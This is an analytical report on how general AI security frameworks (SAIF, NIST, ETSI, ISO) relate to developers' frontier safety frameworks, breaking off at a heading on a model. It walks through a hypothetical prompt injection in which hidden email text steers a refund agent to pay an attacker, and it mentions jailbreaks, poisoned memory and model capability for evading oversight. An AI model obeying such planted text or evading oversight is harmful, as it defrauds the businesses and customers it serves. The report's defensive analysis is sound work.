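# How General AI Security Frameworks Relate to Safety Standards for Particular Models

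## The documents, the parties and the problem

A general AI security framework, such as Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), lists risks to AI systems from any developer and measures against them. A model safety standard is narrower and consists of the thresholds, tests and safeguards that a developer applies to one particular model before and after release. The large AI developers write these rules themselves, mostly in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. They report the results in a system card, which is published with the model and describes its tests, safeguards and known weaknesses.

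Both kinds of document can apply to the same product. A company that builds a customer service tool on another developer's model may follow a general framework for the tool, while the model comes with its developer's system card. Often it is unclear how the two fit together, and who is responsible for the damage when they don't.

In this report, AI security means protecting an AI system, its data and its users from attack or misuse. AI safety means preventing serious harm from an AI system, whether or not anyone attacks it. General frameworks mostly deal with security. Google's *Why SAIF?* places safety, along with fairness and interpretability, under the company's wider responsible AI practices.

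### What each document binds

People in the field use the words "framework", "standard" and "control" loosely. The three are easier to tell apart by what each one constrains.

A framework organises risks and measures but is not binding by itself. Google intends SAIF for any organisation that creates AI models, products or features, which can adopt all, some or none of it.

The Croatian standards institute's *Standard* gives the usual definition of a formal standard as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, with rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. An auditor can check an organisation against such a standard. QMS UK, a certification company, describes a two-stage audit that an organisation must go through before it gets a certificate. The best-known such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry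 project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how to run a management system for AI. The certificate therefore covers how an organisation manages its AI, not how often a given attack succeeds against a given model.

A control is a single measure. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it broadly, as any process, policy, device or practice that modifies risk. It defines *security control* more narrowly, as a safeguard that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. For example, a rule that a person must approve every payment above $50 is a control, and it applies to any system someone assigns it to.

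NIST keeps a large general catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, which organisations adapt with overlays. NIST defines an overlay as a specification of controls and guidance that refines a baseline set. It can be stricter or less strict than the baseline, and it can apply to many systems. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a project to produce overlays for five uses of AI, one of which is a single AI agent. The name dates from October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". That month, the project page offered a concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, but no finished set of controls for agents.

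A developer's safety rule for a model has the smallest reach, since it applies to only one developer and often only one model. It might bar the model's release until the share of attacks that succeed in a specified test falls below a set limit. A "model safety standard" is usually a standard only in the everyday sense, because no outside body has to approve the developer's rule and the developer can change it unless a law prevents that.

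### The model and the system around it

Suppose a retailer wants software to handle customer emails. It rents a language model from an AI company, paying to send text to the model over the internet and get text back. The retailer uses the model to build a support agent, an AI application that can use tools as well as write. The agent reads incoming emails and looks up order records. It can also issue refunds by calling a payment function that takes an order number, an amount and a destination account.

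Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define a present-day model as trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and their architecture (the computational plan for using them). A system is one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. On these definitions, the retailer's standing instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, are part of the system but not the model, because they aren't made of parameters. The same is true of the order database, the refund function and its permissions, and the payment log. A customer's email is part of neither, because it is data passing through the system.

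The EU AI Act makes the same distinction between models and systems. Its recital 97 describes models as essential components of AI systems that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission infers that an AI agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system. It says "typically" because "AI agent" has no legal definition.

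In practice the line between model and system is blurrier than this. Sun and colleagues counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, and 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They traced most of the official ones to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, whose successive documents widened "model" to cover much of what had earlier counted as part of the system. They also point out that the OECD deliberately left open who is liable when an AI system does harm. The EU then adopted very similar wording in a law that has to assign duties to particular companies. A smaller mismatch concerns the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Google's *SAIF risk map components* lists them under "model components", whereas Sun and colleagues' definition places them outside the model they protect, so the label is little help in working out who was responsible for a filter.

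A Chinese court has already had to deal with this boundary. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted over obscene output. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that parts they had added at the system level had elicited the behaviour.

A model can only produce text that amounts to "refund this sum to this account", and the retailer's software then sends the money. A system card may describe the model thoroughly and still contain nothing about this payment function, which the model's developer has never seen.

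### The parties

| Party | What it does | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and supplies the model | The AI company that rents it out |
| Platform provider | Supplies computing, hosting and access management | A cloud company, or the AI company itself |
| Application developer | Builds a product on the model | The retailer's engineers, who wrote the instructions and connected the refund function |
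| Deployer | Puts the finished system to use | The retailer |
| User | Uses the system without building or running it | Customers, and staff who work with the agent |

One company can hold several of these roles. The retailer is both application developer and deployer. If it had hired a software firm to build the agent, the two roles would belong to different companies with a contract between them. CoSAI uses a finer division of eight roles, including separate ones for data suppliers and for makers of the software on which agents run. It also notes that an application developer is both a provider to its own end users and a customer of the model and platform companies.

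Google's *Risks* defines only two parties. Model creators train or develop models, and model consumers use models to build products and applications. Under a literal reading, a shop that bought a finished support agent and built nothing would be neither.

This spread of roles is more typical of generative AI than of older predictive systems. NIST (2025) notes that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application development. A weakness in one widely used model can therefore reach many products, and each product can add its own. The parties also want different things. Norhashim (2026), in *Responsibility for AI*, a report on a Singapore roundtable, observes that developers may want to limit their liability for how others use their models, while deployers want to open new markets and limit their own responsibility.

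### The email that moves money

The support agent receives an email that looks like an ordinary complaint about a late parcel. A second paragraph, written in white on a white background below the visible text, gives a different account number for refunds on this order. The retailer's software places the whole email, including the hidden paragraph, below its own instructions and passes everything to the model. The model responds with a correctly formed refund request that names the stranger's account. Because the request is valid and comes from an authorised agent, the payment function sends the money.

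The attack works because of how language models process text, and nobody had to break into a server or steal a password. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model does not separate instructions from data. It takes all the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model therefore receives the retailer's instructions and the stranger's paragraph as one stretch of text.

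SQL injection, the older attack in that title, also disguises a command as data. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command. David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, and prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a component that has privileges and can be persuaded to use them for someone who doesn't.

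The same article relays a simple design rule. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Strangers can't issue refunds from the retailer's account, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule forbids the retailer's agent altogether, since its job is to read emails and issue refunds. A weaker measure would let the payment function send money only to the card that paid for the order. The model would be as easy to manipulate as before, but this particular theft would fail.

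The retailer is hypothetical, but attackers are already trying the method. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. Three months earlier, Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that another security company, Zscaler, had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

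Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST calls it direct when the attacker is the system's main user, and indirect when a third party plants the text in something the system will read. The refund email is best seen as indirect, though this is arguable, because anyone who writes to a support address is in a sense using the service.

A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Suppose a customer uses an elaborate role-play to get the same support agent to explain how to make a poison. The attacker is the user, and the attack defeats the model provider's training. It moves no money and leaves the retailer's records untouched.

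Some cases fall in between. CoSAI cites a customer who got a car dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a 2024 Chevy Tahoe for $1. The customer was the user, as in a jailbreak. But as far as anyone knows, model providers don't train their models to refuse to sell cars at low prices, so the failure was in the dealer's own set-up, and "direct prompt injection" seems the better name.

Google treats jailbreaks as one type of prompt injection, as did an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The programmer Simon Willison called NIST's grouping a misclassification. Defining prompt injection more narrowly, to exclude jailbreaks, makes it easier to decide who should have prevented which attack, because it separates the provider's refusals from the instructions and permissions that somebody else added.

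An agent can also send money to the wrong person without any attacker, for instance by misreading an order number. Google uses the term "rogue actions" for an agent's unintended actions, whether accidental or malicious. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) lists rogue actions and disclosure of sensitive data as the two key risks of agents.

### Three senses of "above"

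After an incident like the refund, according to CoSAI, the model provider typically blames the configuration, the cloud company points to its customer, and the application team cites the limits of the model. Each may have a document to support its position. The retailer may have worked through SAIF, and the model may have passed every test its developer set. The general framework can sit "above" the model's own standard in several senses, so its rank alone doesn't establish that the model's developer should have met it.

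A general security framework nearly always covers more systems than a safety standard for a particular model. SAIF, for example, applies to AI systems from any developer, while a model's safety standard applies only to that model. But the security framework doesn't necessarily cover more dangers. A frontier safety framework may set thresholds for a model's ability to help with biological weapons, which a security framework may not address at all.

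It can also mean that the framework states an aim and the model's standard makes it specific. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for people who build agents, asks whether the agent's model has built-in safeguards against prompt injection. The retailer can't answer that from the framework, so it needs the system card or its own tests to learn which attacks were tried on this model, how many attempts each attacker had and how often they succeeded. For security risks, the model's standard usually does fill in the framework's aims, but only loosely, because the developer may have designed its tests without considering Google's questionnaire. It can't do so for dangers that the general framework leaves out, since the framework states no aim for them.

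The remaining sense is authority, meaning that the developer has to do what the framework says. Authority doesn't follow from the other two senses and requires a law, a contract or a company's internal rule. The EU AI Act can impose duties on a model provider without the provider's consent. The retailer can try to write a particular injection test into its contract, if it is a big enough customer for the provider to negotiate. Google, which describes SAIF as an outward version of its internal framework, can order its own model teams to follow the internal one. Where none of these applies, a retailer whose model provider ignores SAIF can complain or change supplier, but it can't hold the provider to SAIF.

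## What general AI security frameworks require

### Google's Secure AI Framework

Google published SAIF in 2023 and extended it to agents in October 2025. The framework divides an AI system into four areas: data, infrastructure, model and application. The data area covers what goes into training, and the infrastructure area covers the code, storage and servers the model depends on. The model area includes the filters on inputs and outputs, and the application area includes any agents and plugins (add-on software a model can call).

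Google lists fifteen risks across these areas, and its *Controls* has 24 measures against them. Sixteen of the measures each belong to one of the four areas and address particular risks. For example, cleaning the training data is a measure against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in that data. The other eight are general assurance and governance measures that Google applies to all risks, such as red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) and planning for incidents.

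For each risk, Google also says whether model creators, model consumers or both can mitigate it, based on who is responsible for the relevant controls. The control list separately shows who can implement each control. The table compares the two lists, leaving out the eight general controls.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Who can mitigate it (risk list) | Who can implement the measures against it (control list) |
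|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An attacker alters training data to degrade the model or plant a hidden trigger | Creators | Creators, and consumers that store models |
| Unauthorised training data | The model learns from data that its developer had no right to use | Creators | Creators |
| Model source tampering | Someone alters the model's code or trained parameters | Creators | Creators, and consumers that store models |
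| Excessive data handling | A company collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow | Creators | Both |
| Model exfiltration | Someone steals the model | Both | Creators, and consumers that store models |
| Model deployment tampering | Someone alters the software that puts the model into service | Both | Creators, and consumers that store models |
| Denial of service | Attackers overload the model so that others can't use it | Consumers | Consumers |
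| Model reverse engineering | Someone clones the model by collecting its answers | Consumers | Consumers |
| Insecure integrated component | A weak plugin, library or application lets attackers in | Consumers | Consumers |
| Prompt injection | The model follows an attacker's instructions | Both | Both |
| Model evasion | Small changes to an input, such as stickers on a stop sign, cause a wrong answer | Both | Both |
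| Sensitive data disclosure | The model reveals private or confidential data | Both | Both |
| Inferred sensitive data | The model works out private facts about people that its training data didn't contain | Both | Both |
| Insecure model output | An application passes on the model's output without proper checks | Consumers | Both |
| Rogue actions | An agent does something unintended | Consumers | Both |

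On the risk list, creators alone can mitigate four risks, consumers alone can mitigate five, and both can mitigate six. The split mostly depends on where in the system the mitigation is applied, so creators handle risks that arise in training and consumers handle those that a change to the application can reduce.

One company can be both creator and consumer of a model, which affects who must guard against reverse engineering. Google makes consumers alone responsible for this risk, because the remedy is to limit how many queries an application accepts. But the retailer from the previous section can't limit the queries that a stranger sends directly to the AI company's own service. Only the AI company can do that, and under Google's definitions it then acts as a consumer of its own model. A retailer that read "model consumers" as "customers of the AI company" would accept responsibility for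 queries it has no way to limit.

The label also does not identify who caused the problem. Google's *SAIF Risk Map* shows where each risk enters a system, where it appears and where someone can reduce it, and these are often different places. For instance, insecure output is inherent in AI models because their output is unpredictable, but the remedy is for the application to check the output before anything else uses it. Some denial-of-service attacks use "sponge examples", inputs designed to make the model do as much computation as possible. The weakness is in how the model works, but the defence is again in the application.

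### Where Google's two lists disagree

The two lists differ on five of the fifteen risks. For data poisoning and source tampering, the difference is small because the control list adds consumers only if they store models. A retailer that rents its model over the internet stores none. If it downloaded a model and ran it on its own servers, it would become responsible for measures that the risk list assigns to creators, such as restricting access to the model's files.

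Excessive data handling is a clearer conflict. The risk list assigns it to creators alone, while the control list makes both creators and consumers responsible for managing user data, and consumers also responsible for telling users about it. The control list seems right, because the retailer decides how long to keep its customers' emails and its agent's logs, and the AI company may have no access to either. Google's example of this risk is Samsung's ban on ChatGPT after private source code leaked through its use, which also suggests that the organisation using the model has some responsibility.

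The oddest case is insecure model output, which the risk list defines as output passed on without proper validation. The list gives output validation as the only specific control and names only consumers to implement it. On the control list, both parties can implement output validation, but insecure model output is not among the risks it covers. The control list instead pairs this risk with adversarial training and testing, in which either party trains and tests a model on hostile inputs. For example, if the retailer's agent writes a promotional email containing a link to malware, the retailer can scan its outgoing links and the model provider can train the model to resist the inputs that produce such links, but someone who read only the risk list would miss the second measure.

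The risk list also assigns rogue actions to consumers alone, even though creators can implement one of the measures against them, output validation. Google's later material on agents repeats this consumer-only label. The label is open to dispute because some rogue actions begin with a mistake in the model's reasoning, and a later section discusses this.

Some of these differences may exist because Google revised one list without the other. The control list includes a measure marked "new", and it refers to an "insecure integrated system" where the risk list has "component". A company citing SAIF in a contract should name the particular measure and the party that will carry it out, because the labels alone are too unstable to rely on.

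### The extension to agents

Google's *Focus on Agents* divides an agent into four parts. In the first, the application collects the retailer's instructions and the fraudulent email, and a perception component has to tell trusted commands from untrusted text. The second, the reasoning core, consists of one or more models that make a plan and revise it as new information arrives. The third, orchestration, connects the agent to its memory, reference documents and tools, including the refund function. The fourth, response rendering, turns the agent's output into something a person can view. If the application doesn't clean that output first, a web browser may run malicious code hidden in it.

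An attack can have a delayed effect. Google warns that false information in an agent's memory can influence later tasks. It also describes a calendar invitation containing a hidden rule to open the front door whenever the user says an unrelated keyword. Accidents are also security risks, such as when an agent discloses private data by emailing the wrong "Mike".

Google's most demanding requirement is that the perception component reliably distinguish commands from data. Google recommends separating the system's instructions from other text, often with special control tokens (markers that ordinary users aren't supposed to be able to type). But David C argued in the previous section that language models have no firm boundary between commands and data, and Google describes prompt injection as an inherent risk of AI models. If both are right, an application developer can meet the requirement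 only to some degree, and would need a measurement that Google doesn't set to know how far.

The three controls that Google lists for agents don't depend on the model recognising an attack. All three are for model consumers.

- **Agent permissions:** The agent gets no more tools and powers than its task needs, a principle known as least privilege. These should also change with the request, so that an agent filling in a form shares only the information relevant to that form.
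- **Agent user control:** A user approves any action that changes user data or that the agent takes on the user's behalf.
- **Agent observability:** Logs record the agent's actions, its use of tools and its reasoning, so that people can audit them.

Least privilege, such as limiting refunds to the original payment card, would help the retailer most. User approval is less straightforward because Google's wording doesn't specify who the user is in a case like this. If it is the person who sent the email, the thief would approve the refund. The measure works only if a member of staff approves the refund and checks the account number. Logs wouldn't stop the payment, but they would show which email led to it, which the retailer would need to settle any dispute with its model provider.

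### The NIST documents

NIST covers AI security in several documents, none of them a direct equivalent of SAIF. They range from general questions of management to individual controls.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), released in January 2023 for voluntary use, is the most general framework. It covers trustworthiness as a whole, including fairness and safety as well as security. Its four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage risk. In practice, an organisation using it decides who is accountable for an AI system, works out whom the system could harm, chooses measurements and acts on the results. The organisation also decides how much risk it will tolerate.

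NIST is extending the framework to particular fields, with a profile for generative AI issued in July 2024 and a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. It is also revising the framework itself. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these is a security control, so the change should make little difference to a team protecting an agent from attackers.

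The second document, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), deals only with cybersecurity. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework groups desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each outcome, the profile discusses what AI changes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first area is directly about the retailer's agent.

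Megas and colleagues wrote the profile for any organisation that builds or buys AI, and they assume it already has a cybersecurity programme. They note that AI vulnerabilities tend to be harder to predict, find and diagnose than those of other software, and that some are inherent in the model or its training data. This is a problem for the retailer, which can work around a weakness inside a rented model but cannot repair it.

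The profile is still a draft. NIST planned to follow the December 2025 preliminary version with a fuller public draft in 2026. The project's page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists three working sessions in April and May 2026 to develop the content.

The control overlays are the most concrete of the three. The retailer might use the AI RMF to identify fraudulent refunds as an important risk, and the Cyber AI Profile to include the agent in its plans for detecting and recovering from attacks. An overlay should specify which numbered controls to apply to the agent and how to adapt them. NIST describes the overlays as a starting point and doesn't require any organisation to use them.

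### How NIST makes an overlay

Many controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue have blanks that an organisation fills in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. NIST also publishes baselines, which are sets of controls selected for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, the kind that forecasts or classifies rather than producing text or images. The outline gives the method in three steps:

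1. NIST takes the attacks in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and matches them to controls in the catalogue.
2. It identifies the controls that an organisation should already have, on the assumption that the AI system has moderate impact and that the organisation has applied the moderate baseline.
3. It tailors the controls to the use case. It can fill in blanks, change a control's wording, or add guidance on what the control means for AI.

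The outline has eleven worked examples and lists 48 more candidates. Five of the examples are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six are additions to it. NIST did not change the requirement itself in any of them. It filled in a blank in one and added explanatory guidance to all eleven. So far, the overlay is mostly existing security practice with instructions for applying it to AI.

For example, the catalogue already requires organisations to apply least privilege, which means limiting access to what people and processes need. The overlay extends this to AI agents, models and the automated steps that train them, and suggests that each should have its own identity instead of sharing an account. An organisation could then let the software that trains a model read only one dataset. Google's agent permissions follow the same principle, but the catalogue gives it a control number,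 AC-06, that an assessor can look up.

RA-05, which covers vulnerability scanning, is the one control with a blank that NIST partly filled in. The catalogue leaves the frequency of scans to the organisation. In the outline, NIST asks for a scan when the system goes into service, another after any significant change to the model, and others at intervals that the organisation chooses.

One of NIST's examples would be hard to apply to language models. For the control on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for SQL injection. That may work for one of the outline's two use cases, in which a model reads sensor data to predict when machines will fail. However, the hidden paragraph in the retailer's email contains no system command, only an ordinary sentence with an account number. A filter could catch some such sentences,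 but they follow no fixed grammar that it could check for, so the agent overlay will need a different approach.

### A late project with a new name

NIST plans overlays for five uses of AI, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI (fine-tuning means further training of an existing model for a particular task)
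- using a single AI agent
- using several agents that work together
- security controls for AI developers

The retailer's refund agent falls under the third use. The first two uses and the last will each have their own volume, and the two kinds of agent system will share one. An introductory volume will explain the method. The overlay for developers also depends on an unfinished mapping between NIST documents.

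The project is running late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft of one overlay early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target for the predictive overlay to the quarter ending in June 2026. In May, Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that the predictive draft was due in the summer and the agent draft by early autumn, with final versions by 2027. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the newest document there was still the January outline, and no full draft of any overlay had appeared.

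In the October update, NIST renamed Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the executive order on "Super Intelligence" (SI), dated 29 September 2026. The scope is the same, and it includes ordinary predictive software that is not superintelligent in the usual sense.

NIST didn't change documents it had already issued, so both the old and new terms are in use. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the agency's topic page on AI, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. The new abbreviation also clashes with the control catalogue, where "SI" has long been the prefix for controls on system and information integrity. SI-04, for example, covers system monitoring and has no special connection with AI.

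In November 2026, NIST released a public draft revision of the taxonomy of attacks that the overlays draw on (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on attacks against agents and indexes them separately. Comments close on 18 December. The first step in making an overlay is to match attacks with controls, so the draft will probably be used in the overlay for agents, though it isn't a set of controls itself.

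### ETSI, ISO and the Cloud Security Alliance

SAIF and the NIST documents are guidance that an organisation can adopt in part. Some other documents contain requirements that an assessor can check one by one.

EN 304 223 is a standard for the security of AI models and systems from ETSI, a European standards organisation. It developed from a British government code of practice from January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover a system's life from design to retirement, and it assigns detailed provisions to developers, system operators and data custodians (those who control the data a system uses). It partly overlaps with SAIF, but it distinguishes requirements from recommendations. For instance, developers must test a model's security before releasing it to operators, who must then test the system before deploying it.

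ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. The standard requires a management system consisting of policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting faults. It covers more subjects than EN 304 223 but has less technical detail about attacks.

ISO/IEC 27090 describes security threats to AI systems, including data poisoning and model theft, and gives guidance on how to deal with them. It sets no requirements, so an organisation can't be certified against it alone. ISO sent a draft to its national members in 2025.

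The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a list of controls in 18 domains. The matrix addresses several groups, including model providers and companies that build applications on models. The Alliance published *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* on 22 June 2026.

The audit and assurance domain, for example, requires a model provider to write an audit policy and review it at least once a year. The provider must also arrange an independent assessment every year, with assessors from outside the teams that build the system. When auditors find a fault, the provider writes a plan to correct it, and the guidelines recommend checking the fix with further tests or red teaming.

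| Document | For whom | Level of detail | Can an auditor check it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Thirteen principles with detailed provisions | Yes, provision by provision | Published |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Requirements for managing AI, with little on particular attacks | Yes, with a certificate for the organisation | Published in 2023 |
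| ISO/IEC 27090 | Organisations that need to protect AI systems | Guidance on particular threats | Not for a certificate of its own | Draft in 2025 |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Model providers, application providers and others | Controls in 18 domains, with separate guidelines for each role | Yes, and it requires a yearly independent assessment | Model provider guidelines released in June 2026 |

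EN 304 223 is probably the most useful of these for the retailer, because it assigns security tasks to both the company that supplies a model and the one that operates the system. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is easier to ask for and compare, but it covers only how the supplier manages AI.

### Who sets a pass mark?

None of the frameworks and standards above is known to set a pass mark for a model's behaviour, such as a rule that hidden instructions in an email must succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts in a particular test. SAIF calls for adversarial training and testing but gives no score that the model must reach. The AI RMF lets the organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. EN 304 223 requires security testing but sets no maximum failure rate, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation's processes. The AICM's guidelines on correcting audit findings recommend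 tracking a model's results in security tests and whether its resistance to hostile inputs improves, but they set no target for either.

Leaving the number out makes sense because an attack success rate is meaningful only for a stated set of attacks and number of tries, and attackers change their methods faster than standards bodies revise their documents. The tolerable rate also depends on what the system can do. If an agent only drafts replies for a person to check, a 1% attack success rate may be a nuisance. If the agent can issue refunds, an attacker who sends it ten thousand emails could get about a hundred fraudulent refunds at the same rate.

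Compliance with a general framework reveals little about how models differ. Suppose that in some test, 1 in 200 injection attempts succeed against one model and 1 in 5 succeed against another. Both developers could truthfully report that they carry out adversarial training and testing, pass their yearly audits and hold the same certificate.

NIST's outline for predictive AI comes closest to setting a pass mark. Under its guidance for control SA-15(01), on quality metrics, an organisation isn't expected to deploy a model that falls short of the metrics it has defined. These can include resistance to known types of attack, and they are meant to be the same whether the organisation trained the model itself or bought it from a vendor. If NIST carried this control over to agents, the retailer could refuse to deploy a rented model that exceeded a set limit, but it would still have to choose the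 test and the limit itself.

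## What developers set for a particular model

General frameworks leave others to set the pass mark, and the obvious candidate to set it for a model's own behaviour is the model's developer. Large developers set limits in their frontier safety frameworks, though mostly for dangers much more serious than a fraudulent refund. A typical rule is that a model able to help someone make a biological weapon needs certain safeguards before release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Some laws now require such a framework, as a later section explains.

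These frameworks are also general, but each covers only one company's models. Google DeepMind's applies to all of Google's frontier models and doesn't mention any by name. The test results, the developer's choice of safeguards and the decision to release are specific to each model.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind built version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) around "critical capability levels". To define one, staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities the model would need. The framework also introduced "tracked capability levels" for abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

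| Subject | Kind of level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Tracked | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm |
| The same weapons | Critical | Helps such attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
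| Harmful manipulation | Critical, exploratory | Substantially changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same scale of expected harm |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Speeding up AI research | Critical | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
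| Automating AI research | Critical | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

None of these levels contains a number, and Google DeepMind doesn't specify how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (2025) as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

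Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations", which test directly for dangerous abilities, to find out how close a model is to a critical level. Testers try to give the model the extra software and computing power that outsiders would probably add, because a model without them may look weaker than the products people build with it. Each critical level also has a slightly lower alert threshold, meant to flag a model that could reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

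Google normally runs the full assessment on a new frontier model before anyone outside the company uses it. A later version needs another assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google can also skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff examine how near it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. Crossing the threshold doesn't block a release. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may instead plan to move the alert threshold. This can be sensible, since an alert that every new model triggers is useless, but it also lets a company change the threshold that its own model crossed.

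The safeguards are security measures and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's parameters from theft and tampering. Google DeepMind uses SAIF for these, which is the clearest link between Google's general security framework and its rules for particular models. Google DeepMind also recommends a level of security for each critical level. Deployment measures make a released model harder to misuse, and include training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, checking users' identities and fixing jailbreaks. Google DeepMind doesn't prescribe a fixed set of deployment measures for any level. Its staff build safeguards, attack them, estimate the remaining risk and repeat the process.

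A release then depends on whether the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, an argument, which others can assess, that the severe risks are now acceptably low. They may consider how well the safeguards held up in tests, how widely Google will release the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

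When assessing misuse risk, Google may also consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google's release probably adds little risk, because attackers can already use the rival's model. This reasoning is sensible for a single company, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google DeepMind acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that some of its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

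The framework's governance section is one paragraph long and identifies no committee or officer. A commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but calls this section thin, and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

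### How Anthropic and OpenAI differ

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework follow the same basic pattern of capability, test, safeguard and decision. They differ in when a duty begins and how openly they identify the decision-makers.

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Anthropic, policy as rewritten in 2026 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a duty | A model reaches a tracked or critical level, or an earlier alert threshold | A model reaches a capability threshold; regular risk reports are due in any case | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
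| Who decides | An unnamed "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group |
| What the company may change | Levels, tests and safeguards, with a review at least once a year | The whole policy, with the board's approval | The whole framework, and its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |

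The companies have also differed in how they handle doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports tests under an earlier version of the policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of help with weapons that called for ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them. A month earlier, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached High in any category, according to the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. Google DeepMind allows for doubt by setting alert thresholds with a margin below the critical level.

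Thresholds also differ in timing. Google's critical level for faster AI research applies once the acceleration has happened, while Anthropic's threshold for the same danger also applies if the company only expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. At Google, the same expectation might set off an alert, but it wouldn't by itself put a model at the critical level.

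Any of the companies can also change its promises. Anthropic once pledged to hold back models for which it lacked the required safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy, dropping that pledge as a general rule and separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that stopping alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. That may be correct, but customers who had relied on the old pledge had no say in the change.

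### Gemini 4 Argon

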